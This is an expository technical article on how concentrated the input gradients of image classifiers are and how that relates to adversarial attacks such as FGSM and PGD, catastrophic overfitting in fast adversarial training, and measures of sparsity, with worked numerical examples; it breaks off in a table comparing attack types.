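# Concentration of input gradients in deep networks and its relation to adversarial vulnerability

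## What are input gradients, adversarial attacks and fast adversarial training?

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes. Its input gradient is the vector of derivatives of its loss with respect to each pixel value, so it gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when a pixel changes slightly. Attackers use the gradient to compute small changes to an image that make the classifier err, and defenders use it to produce training examples that make such attacks harder. Gradient concentration is the degree to which a gradient's total magnitude lies in a few coordinates rather than being spread fairly evenly across nearly all of them. Published evidence is mixed on whether trained networks have concentrated gradients and whether concentration is related to their vulnerability. Much of the recent interest comes from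 a failure in a form of defensive training that needs little computation.

### The input gradient and its norms

Experiments usually use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and each pixel has three colour values, so a picture is a list x of d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which most researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, d is about 150,000.

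A network turns the list x into one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual loss is the cross-entropy, ℓ = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. This loss is close to zero when p_y is near one, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss, and for that it needs the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The same procedure, backpropagation, also yields the derivatives with respect to x while the weights stay fixed:

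g = (∂ℓ/∂x₁, ∂ℓ/∂x₂, …, ∂ℓ/∂x_d)

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value. If one of its entries is 4, raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.04. A negative entry, such as −2, means that the loss rises when the pixel value falls. Some researchers differentiate a class score instead of the loss, which gives a different vector.

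There are several ways to measure the size of such a vector. An input with four coordinates might, for example, have the gradient g = (4, −2, 2, 1).

| Norm | Calculation | Value for g |
|---|---|---|
| l1, ‖g‖₁ | sum of the magnitudes | 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 |
| l2, ‖g‖₂ | square root of the sum of squares | √25 = 5 |
| l4, ‖g‖₄ | fourth root of the sum of fourth powers | ⁴√289 ≈ 4.12 |
| l-infinity, ‖g‖∞ | largest magnitude | 4 |

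The l1 norm is the sum of the magnitudes of all coordinates. Norms of higher order depend more on the largest entry, and the l-infinity norm depends only on that entry. Ratios between these norms therefore indicate how concentrated a vector is.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition. For an input x that the classifier labels correctly, the threat model is the set of all valid inputs within a distance ε (epsilon) of x, under a chosen distance measure. Any input in that set that the classifier mislabels is an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly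 under a stated attack.

The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the attacker can make. Under the l-infinity threat model, the attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The l2 threat model bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can make a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. In a sparse threat model, the attacker may change at most k coordinates, by any amount that leaves a valid image.

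The same ε permits changes of different sizes under different threat models. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an l2 length of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is 55 times the maximum allowed by an l2 bound of 8/255. For an ImageNet picture, the factor is nearly 390. A network may also do well under one threat model and badly under another, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which attacks it covers.

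### One-step attacks: the fast gradient sign method

For a small enough change δ, the loss is approximately linear in the input:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δ_d g_d

An attacker under the l-infinity bound wants to make the sum on the right as large as possible with every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. The terms do not interact, so the attacker can treat each one separately. The best choice is to move each coordinate the full distance ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry:

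δ = ε · sign(g)

Each coordinate then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, so the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₁. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With the gradient above and ε = 0.1, the change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the predicted rise is 0.9. Under an l2 bound of the same size, the best change is proportional to g, ε · g/‖g‖₂, and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂ = 0.5.

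Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this arithmetic as an explanation for adversarial examples. If the gradient entries have average magnitude m, the predicted rise is ε·m·d, which grows with the number of coordinates d even though each still moves by at most ε. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect, because its contributions cancel on average. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

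For logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the l-infinity bound permits. For a deep network there is no such guarantee, because the attack depends on the accuracy of a linear approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along straight lines through the input space and found markedly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions, so the approximation is less reliable in the direction FGSM uses. FGSM still often succeeds, but its failure on a given input is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists there.

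### Stronger attacks: PGD and AutoAttack

The obvious remedy is to take several smaller steps and to compute a fresh gradient at each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the update

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ℓ(x)))

where α is the step size and Π is a projection that returns any point outside the threat model to the nearest point inside it. Under an l-infinity bound the projection simply clips each coordinate. Attackers usually start from a random point in the permitted region and may restart several times; PGD-50 takes 50 steps.

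In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy fell as the attack took more steps, from 87.3% on unaltered test pictures to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An evaluation with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten points. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures, and the final losses fell in a narrow band without outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

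That conjecture needs some qualification, because PGD can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. Croce and Hein blame its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The second cause bears directly on the study of input gradients. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇ℓ = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ (summing over the wrong classes i)

If the network is extremely confident, p_y is almost one, every other pᵢ is almost zero, and all the terms nearly vanish. Computer arithmetic then rounds many entries to exactly zero. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero at almost every coordinate and PGD made no progress. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which cannot change the classifier's decisions, restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. A gradient full of zeros may therefore reflect the scale of the logits rather than insensitivity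 to most pixels, which can distort measurements of concentration as well as weaken attacks.

The same researchers assembled AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the classifier repeatedly and uses no gradients. The researchers ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models.

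Many of the defences that fail in this way appear strong because of gradient masking, where the gradients no longer guide an attack although adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this kind of effect. They broke six completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs: a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, an attack without gradient access that beats one with it, or random search that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. The last of the four attacks in AutoAttack is useful for testing such defences because masked gradients do not affect it.

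### Adversarial training and its cheap version

Adversarial training was among the few defences that survived this scrutiny. Instead of minimising the loss on the training pictures as they are, it minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where θ stands for the weights. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice each training step runs PGD on the current batch of pictures and then updates the weights on the altered pictures.

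Adversarial training is slow because an attack with N steps needs N extra gradient computations for every batch, so training takes roughly N times as long as usual. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the original recipe with seven-step PGD on their own hardware at 4,966 minutes, or more than 80 hours, for one CIFAR-10 network.

Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with a single attack step, so it takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples and reduced its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested it against the same attack they had used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples at larger ε had no robustness to PGD. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) pointed out a flaw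 in the training objective. A network can reach a low loss by becoming robust, but also by changing so that the single-step attack no longer finds harmful inputs. For some years, most researchers thought the single-step method was not worth pursuing.

Wong and colleagues revived FGSM training by moving each image to a random point within the permitted region before the FGSM step, then clipping the result back into that region. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the random start raised accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts from 0.00% to 44.01%. A slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, on a par with methods that need far more computation, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%. With standard techniques for speeding up training, they reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes.

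They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During fast adversarial training, accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly collapses, often within a single pass through the data, while the network still resists the one-step attack used for training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy on clean pictures does not reveal the collapse, and that accuracy under FGSM can even exceed accuracy on clean pictures. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) report that FGSM training on ImageNet at ε = 6/255 produced a network with 48.55% accuracy on clean pictures and 0.08% under PGD-50.

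FGSM training with a random start can still collapse. When de Jorge and colleagues raised the training ε on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 12/255 and kept the test ε at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 46.08% to zero. They also saw the collapse under l1 and l2 threat models, though mostly at far larger bounds than researchers normally use.

Weak attacks can fail to reveal catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a CIFAR-10 run through its collapse and found that accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while robustness to a ten-step attack collapsed. Pan identifies this end state as gradient masking. Avoiding the collapse matters in practice because fast training is now competitive without it. Pan's method, which resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops, reaches 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10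 under AutoAttack.

Like the other one-step methods here, FGSM keeps the sign of each gradient entry and discards its magnitude. The earlier gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) and the gradient (8.7, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same signs and the same l1 norm, so FGSM makes the same change to the input and predicts the same rise in the loss, 0.9 at ε = 0.1. In the second case, though, one coordinate accounts for 0.87 of the 0.9, and the other three move just as far for almost no gain. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) hypothesise that catastrophic overfitting arises when gradients this concentrated are combined with the l-infinity bound. Yet adversarially trained networks, which resist attack better than ordinary ones, tend to have sparser gradients. This seems to point the other way, so it is unclear whether the unevenness that sign attacks ignore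 matters.

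## How is the concentration of a gradient measured?

The gradients (4, −2, 2, 1) and (8.7, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same l1 norm, 9, but their l2 norms are 5 and about 8.7. For a fixed l1 norm, the l2 norm is smallest when all magnitudes are equal and largest when only one entry is non-zero. Several measures of concentration therefore divide one norm by another. Doubling every entry doubles both norms, so the ratio does not depend on the gradient's overall size. Other measures sort the magnitudes, take their logarithms or count the small ones. Two measures can rank the same pair of gradients in opposite orders.

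### Participation ratios and the sign angle

A coordinate's share of the l1 norm is ρᵢ = |gᵢ| / ‖g‖₁, and the shares add up to one. Under FGSM, ρᵢ is also the coordinate's share of the predicted rise in the loss. PR1 is one over the sum of the squared shares:

PR1 = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)² = 1 / Σρᵢ²

If k coordinates have equal magnitudes and all the others are zero, each of the k shares is 1/k, their squares add up to 1/k, and PR1 is k. PR1 is therefore an effective number of active coordinates, though it need not be a whole number. It is 81/25 = 3.24 for (4, −2, 2, 1) and 1.07 for (8.7, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). PR1 lies between 1 and d because ‖g‖₂² ≤ ‖g‖₁² ≤ d‖g‖₂². *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this inequality to compare sign-based training with ordinary gradient descent.

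The participation ratio, PR, replaces the magnitudes with their squares:

PR = (‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖₄)⁴ = (Σgᵢ²)² / Σgᵢ⁴

Squaring gives large entries more weight, so PR never exceeds PR1. For the same two gradients, PR is 2.16 and 1.00. Under an l2 bound, the best small change is proportional to g, and coordinate i supplies gᵢ² / ‖g‖₂² of the predicted rise. PR is therefore the effective number of coordinates that contribute to an l2 attack, and PR1 is the corresponding number for FGSM.

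PR1 also fixes the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector. The dot product of the two is ‖g‖₁, and the sign vector has length √d, so

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂) = √(PR1/d)

The angle is 26° for (4, −2, 2, 1) and 59° for (8.7, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The formula assumes that no entry is exactly zero. Most software sets the sign of zero to zero, so a sign vector with k non-zero entries has length √k. A CIFAR-10 gradient with one non-zero entry would then point in the same direction as its sign vector, although the formula gives an angle of 89°.

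### Hoyer sparsity, the Gini index, thresholded sparsity and the entropy gap

Hoyer sparsity rescales the ratio of l1 to l2 norm so that it runs from 0 for equal magnitudes to 1 for a single active coordinate:

Hoyer = (√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1) = (√d − √PR1) / (√d − 1)

For inputs of the same size, Hoyer sparsity and PR1 contain the same information but rank gradients in opposite orders. Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004) added explicit control over sparseness to a method that represents data as sums of non-negative parts. Statisticians in that field still use the score. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) adopts it because rescaling does not affect it, but remarks that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. This criticism is fair, since a vector can score high without containing any zeros.

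The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Sort the magnitudes from smallest to largest and write |g|₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (|g|₍ₖ₎ / ‖g‖₁) · (d − k + ½) / d

The Gini index of a gradient with d coordinates is 0 when all coordinates have equal magnitude and 1 − 1/d when only one is nonzero. It equals twice the area between the diagonal and a curve that plots the smallest coordinates' share of the total magnitude against the fraction of coordinates included.

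Thresholded sparsity is the fraction of gradient coordinates with |gᵢ| < τ for a fixed cut-off τ. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) report it at several cut-offs alongside Hoyer sparsity. They use cut-offs instead of counting zeros because very few entries of a real gradient are exactly zero, even when most are tiny.

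Mehouachi and Jabari added the entropy gap. It is the difference between two averages of −log ρᵢ, one that counts every coordinate equally and one that weights each coordinate by its share:

ΔH = −(1/d) Σ log ρᵢ − (−Σ ρᵢ log ρᵢ)

The second average is the Shannon entropy of the shares. They use the gap as a coefficient in a formula for choosing the attack norm, and they also plot it as a measure of concentration.

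### Four gradients worked by hand

The gradient (3, 1, 1, 1) has an l1 norm of 6 and shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The squared shares add up to 1/4 + 3/36 = 1/3, so PR1 is 3. With natural logarithms, −log ρᵢ is 0.69 for the large coordinate and 1.79 for each small one. The plain average is 1.52 and the weighted average is 1.24. The entropy gap is the difference between them, which is 0.27 when computed before rounding. For (9, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 3/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12. Their squares add up to 7/12, so PR1 is 12/7, or about 1.71. The plain average is 1.94 and the weighted average is 0.84, so the gap is 1.10.

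| Gradient | PR1 | PR | Sign angle | Hoyer | Gini | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.71 | 30° | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| (9, 1, 1, 1) | 1.71 | 1.07 | 49° | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| (1, 1, 0.001, 0.001) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 45° | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.45 |

All the measures agree on the first three rows but not on the last. By PR1, PR and Hoyer sparsity, (1, 1, 0.001, 0.001) is less concentrated than (9, 1, 1, 1), yet its entropy gap is more than three times as large. The two have almost the same Gini index.

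The gap behaves this way because it is the sum of two quantities. The first, log d minus the Shannon entropy, grows when a few coordinates hold most of the total, and it can never exceed log d. The second, the unweighted average of −log ρᵢ minus log d, grows without limit as any coordinate approaches zero. For (9, 1, 1, 1), each quantity is 0.55. For (1, 1, 0.001, 0.001), the first is 0.69 and the second is 2.76. Shrinking the two small entries to 0.000001 doubles the gap to 6.91, while PR1 stays at 2.00. If an entry is exactly zero, the gap is infinite.

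Concentration can therefore rise while the gap falls. Going from (1, 1, 0.001, 0.001) to (9, 1, 1, 1) lowers PR1 from 2.00 to 1.71 and the gap from 3.45 to 1.10. Mehouachi and Jabari report that PR1 and the gap fell together at the onset of catastrophic overfitting. The formulas allow this, but a smaller gap by itself means that a gradient is more even or that its smallest entries are less extreme, so the fall in the gap does not separately confirm that gradients concentrate.

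### Origins and earlier uses

PR comes from the physics of disordered materials. In a perfectly regular crystal, an electron's wave function extends over the whole lattice. In 1958 Philip Anderson showed that enough disorder can confine it to a small region, an effect called Anderson localisation. The squared amplitude of the wave function at a site is the probability of finding the electron there, and PR is one over the sum of the squared probabilities. As the lattice grows, the PR of an extended state grows in proportion to the number of sites, while that of a localised state levels off. Physicists therefore judge localisation by how PR changes with the size of the system, a comparison that can't be made from a PR value at only one image size.

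Mehouachi and Jabari derive PR1 from PR by replacing the vector of ones in PR's formula with the gradient's sign vector. The result is the squared ratio of the gradient's l1 norm to its l2 norm. This ratio was already used in compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, and is known there as numerical sparsity. It never exceeds the number of non-zero entries, and unlike that number it hardly changes when noise turns zeros into tiny values.

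The closest precedent is in optimisation. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, studied a training method that moves every weight of a network by the same distance and uses only the sign of each gradient entry, much as FGSM does with pixels. They defined the density of a vector as

φ(v) = ‖v‖₁² / (d ‖v‖₂²)

which is PR1/d. Their convergence bounds depend on how dense the gradient is compared with the noise in its estimate and with the curvature of the loss. If the gradient is much sparser than the curvature, the sign method pushes many weights along sharply curved directions in which the gradient was small. FGSM treats pixels in a similar way, although its aim is to raise the loss rather than lower it.

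Bernstein and colleagues also measured density while training a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. At the start of each pass through the data, they computed the exact average gradient and the standard deviation of each entry, and found that both vectors were dense throughout. These gradients were taken with respect to the weights and averaged over the training set, so they provide no evidence about the input gradient of a single picture. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* warns against assuming that the density stays above some minimum everywhere and treats it as something to measure. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extends the idea of density from vectors to matrices by replacing the entries with singular values.

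### Tests for a measure of sparsity

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures against six properties that a measure should have, four of which come from the study of wealth inequality.

| Criterion | Change to the magnitudes | Required effect on sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | move some magnitude from a larger entry to a smaller one without reversing their order | falls |
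| Scaling | multiply every entry by the same positive number | none |
| Rising Tide | add the same positive number to every entry | falls |
| Cloning | append a copy of the whole vector | none |
| Bill Gates | make one entry ever larger | rises |
| Babies | append zeros | rises |

Only the Gini index passed all six criteria. Hoyer sparsity failed only Cloning, and the failure is slight for long vectors. Hurley and Rickard consider both measures satisfactory when the number of coordinates is fixed, as it is for a given image format. Thresholded sparsity failed five criteria, including Scaling.

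PR has a less obvious defect. Hurley and Rickard tested its reciprocal, a form of kurtosis, and found that it fails the Robin Hood criterion. Their counterexample changes (0.3, 1, 2) into (0.31, 0.99, 2). The new vector is more even, but PR falls from 1.523 to 1.518, which wrongly indicates more concentration. This happens because the transfer between the two smaller entries reduces the sum of squares, so the unchanged largest entry makes up a larger share of it. PR1 correctly rises, from 2.139 to 2.145. Differences this small hardly matter in practice, but the defect is a reason to prefer PR1 when the two measures disagree.

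The plain ratio of l2 to l1 norm satisfies Rising Tide, although their table lists it as failing because of an algebraic slip. For vectors with the same number of entries, this ratio ranks sparsity exactly as Hoyer sparsity does, and Hoyer sparsity passes. In their own test case, adding 0.5 to each entry of (1, 3, 5) lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires.

The density PR1/d was not among the fifteen measures, but it meets all six criteria if a lower density counts as greater sparsity. Cloning leaves the density unchanged because it doubles both PR1 and d, and adding zeros lowers it because only d rises. The quantity d/PR1 − 1 is the squared coefficient of variation of the magnitudes (their variance divided by the square of their mean), which economists have long used to measure inequality.

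Measures that pass these tests can still rank gradients differently. For example, no series of Robin Hood transfers leads from (9, 1, 1, 1) to a multiple of (1, 1, 0.001, 0.001), or back. When the two vectors are scaled to the same sum, the first has the larger top entry, but the second has the larger total for its top two entries, so the criteria don't determine which is more concentrated. Whether a gradient with one dominant pixel should count as more concentrated than one with two equal pixels and almost nothing else depends on what the measure is for. For FGSM, PR1 has the advantage of being directly linked to the attack through the sign angle.

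### What a gradient without structure looks like

An effective number of 1,956 out of 3,072 coordinates may seem to show that a third of the pixels hardly matter. It is exactly what random noise would give. Suppose that the entries of a gradient are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average magnitude is σ√(2/π), the average square is σ² and the average fourth power is 3σ⁴. For large d,

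PR1 ≈ (dσ√(2/π))² / (dσ²) = 2d/π

PR ≈ (dσ²)² / (3dσ⁴) = d/3

So PR1/d is about 0.64, PR/d is about 0.33, and the sign angle is about 37°. At the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, PR1/d typically varies by only about one per cent by chance. The table gives the same calculation for entries that are uniform between −M and M, and for the Laplace distribution, which has more values near zero and more extreme ones than the Gaussian. The Hoyer scores are for d = 3,072.

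| Entries | PR1/d | PR/d | Sign angle | Hoyer | Gini | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal magnitudes | 1 | 1 | 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| uniform | 0.75 | 0.56 | 30° | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian | 0.64 | 0.33 | 37° | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Laplace | 0.50 | 0.17 | 45° | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Whether a gradient counts as concentrated depends on what it is compared with, such as Gaussian noise. Lunk and colleagues, for example, found Hoyer scores of about 0.12 for naturally trained two-layer networks and about 0.20 for adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks therefore had sparser gradients than the naturally trained ones, but not sparser than Gaussian noise.

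PR1/d can fall below the Gaussian value without a handful of pixels dominating. If half the coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation three times that of the other half, perhaps because an object fills half the picture, PR1/d drops to 0.51. Values near 0.5 are therefore compatible with mild differences between regions of an image, but a PR1/d of 0.05 would be hard to explain this way.

### Which gradient, at which point, in which coordinates

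Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same network and get different answers, because they differentiate different things. Mehouachi and Jabari use the gradient of the loss. Lunk and colleagues use the gradient of the network's output for the true class, as is usual for saliency maps, which are pictures of how strongly each pixel influences a prediction. In a two-class network with a single output, the two gradients differ only by a factor, so every scale-free measure gives the same result for both. With more classes, the earlier formula for the loss gradient rearranges into a weighted sum of differences:

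∇ℓ = Σ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Anything that the class scores have in common cancels. If ∇z_y is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the only serious rival has ∇zᵢ = (4, 1, 1, 1), the score gradient has a PR1 of 4, while the loss gradient is proportional to (3, 0, 0, 0) and has a PR1 of 1. Adding the same function of the image to every logit would change the score gradients but none of the predicted probabilities. For questions about attacks on the loss, the loss gradient is the better choice.

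Attribution methods are further removed from the input gradient. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied the Gini index to Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the actual one and multiplies each entry by the difference between the two images. A pixel that matches the baseline gets a value of zero whatever its gradient, so a mostly black picture with a black baseline has sparse attributions for reasons that have little to do with the network. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, computed the Gini index of both raw gradients and Integrated Gradients for the same image classifiers. Integrated Gradients were sparser in every comparison, so results from the two methods should not be combined in one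 table.

The measured concentration also depends on where the gradient is taken. Plain FGSM training uses the gradient at the clean image, while FGSM with a random start uses the gradient at a randomly shifted image. The two gradients are almost the same where the loss is nearly linear. During catastrophic overfitting, the gradient can change sharply within the permitted region, so concentration at clean test images may differ from concentration at the points where training computes its attacks.

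Averaging gradients across pictures before measuring their concentration can reverse the result. The gradients (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) each have a PR1 of 1, but their average, (1, 1, 1, 1), has a PR1 of 4. Conversely, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1) are both perfectly even, but their average, (1, 0, 0, 0), has a PR1 of 1. To learn about individual attacks, one has to compute the measure for each picture and then average the results. Even then, an average Hoyer score does not convert exactly into an average PR1, because the Hoyer score depends on the square root of PR1.

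Noise in the gradient can raise or lower PR1. Mehouachi and Jabari add independent uniform noise between −M and M to every entry and show that when M is smaller than every entry's magnitude, the noise lowers PR1 on average because it makes the entries less equal. Stronger noise can raise PR1 by enlarging entries that were almost zero. Their condition for a likely rise is κ > ν/3, where κ is the average over all coordinates of (1 − |gᵢ|/M)², with the term set to zero when |gᵢ| > M, and ν is M‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂². A concentrated gradient with many tiny entries easily meets this condition. The result applies to noise added to the gradient itself. Noise added to the image passes through the network first and may have a different effect.

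Concentration also depends on the coordinate system. A Fourier transform describes an image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and in its standard normalised form it preserves the l2 norm but not the l1 or l4 norm. The gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0), so PR1 falls from 4 to 1, while a gradient with one nonzero pixel spreads over all frequencies. Pixels are the natural coordinates for l-infinity and sparse attacks because those threat models limit changes pixel by pixel. An l2 bound has no preferred axes, so the choice of coordinates is a convention. Independent Gaussian entries with equal variance look the same in both systems, which is another reason to use them as the reference point. Concentration also depends on whether a paper counts each colour value separately or merges each pixel's three values before measuring.

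### Small gradients and concentrated gradients

With a cut-off of 0.5, the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) has a thresholded sparsity of zero. If every entry is divided by ten, the sparsity becomes 100%, although PR1 is still 3.24 and FGSM changes the image in exactly the same way. Thresholded sparsity therefore can't be used to tell a small gradient from a concentrated one. This is a serious weakness when comparing ordinary with adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training makes gradients smaller. Lunk and colleagues found both a lower l1 norm and more entries below each cut-off after adversarial training, but shrinkage alone could produce both. Their Hoyer scores are the relevant evidence on concentration because they don't depend on the gradient's scale.

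The units of the input cause the same problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every derivative is 255 times smaller, and many more of them fall below a fixed cut-off. Many programs also subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by that channel's standard deviation, which multiplies the derivatives by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 the three standard deviations are all close to 0.25, so this step cuts gradients to about a quarter of their size but changes PR1 by only about a thousandth. Scaling every pixel separately could change PR1 much more, because it can considerably alter the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

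Confident predictions make the loss gradient nearly vanish. In exact arithmetic, this need not affect the scale-free measures much. With two classes it has no effect on them, and with more classes it changes only the weights of the rival classes in the sum. On a computer, however, the smallest entries round to zero first, which makes the gradient look more concentrated than it is. If all entries round to zero, PR1 is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Leaving out such pictures biases the sample towards those with less confident predictions.

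A common safeguard is to add a small constant to every magnitude, as Mehouachi and Jabari do when they compute their attack. When the gradient is much smaller than the constant, all the magnitudes become nearly equal and the gradient looks perfectly even. The entropy gap is especially sensitive to the choice of constant. If half the entries have magnitude 1 and the other half are zero, a constant of 10⁻⁸ gives a gap of 9.2 and a constant of 10⁻¹² gives 13.8, while PR1/d is 0.50 in both cases. Dividing the logits by a constant, as Croce and Hein do, avoids most of the rounding, as does differentiating the difference between the two highest logits.

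## In theory, does a concentrated gradient make a classifier easier to attack?

If the loss is treated as linear near the image, the answer depends on the threat model. Compared with an even gradient of the same l2 norm, a concentrated gradient makes a classifier less vulnerable to an attacker who may change every pixel slightly, and more vulnerable to one who may change a few pixels a lot. An l2 attacker does equally well against both. These results are only as accurate as the linear approximation.

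### The loss increase under each kind of attack

In the linear approximation, a change δ raises the loss by δ₁g₁ + … + δ_d g_d. The lp norm of the change is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and Hölder's inequality limits the rise:

Σ δᵢgᵢ ≤ ‖δ‖_p · ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

An attacker can always make the two sides equal by choosing a δ that matches the sign of every gradient entry and divides the budget among the coordinates in the right proportions. The largest predicted rise under an lp bound of ε is therefore ε‖g‖_q, where the lq norm is the dual of the lp norm. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) started from this result to develop a theory of why large images are easy to attack.

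| The attacker may | Best change | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|
| change every coordinate by up to ε (l-infinity) | all coordinates by ε, along the gradient's signs | ε‖g‖₁ |
| make a change of Euclidean length ε (l2) | proportional to g | ε‖g‖₂ |
| make changes whose magnitudes add up to ε (l1) | the whole budget on the largest entry | ε‖g‖∞ |
| change k coordinates by up to c each (sparse) | the k largest entries by c | c × the sum of the k largest magnitudes |

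Since PR1 is the squared ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm, the rise under the l-infinity bound splits into two factors besides ε:

ε‖g‖₁ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · √PR1

The l2 norm measures the gradient's size, while √PR1 depends only on how the gradient is spread across the input dimensions. If two gradients have the same l2 norm, the more concentrated one has a lower PR1, so an FGSM attack raises the loss less, to first order.

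A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 input values, so if its gradient is spread evenly and has an l2 norm of 1, every entry has magnitude 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A concentrated gradient with the same norm could have 30 entries of magnitude 1/√30, or 0.183, and zeros everywhere else.

| Attack | Even gradient | 30 active coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| every coordinate by 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.17 |
| a change of l2 length 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
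| the 10 largest coordinates by 1 each | 0.18 | 1.83 |

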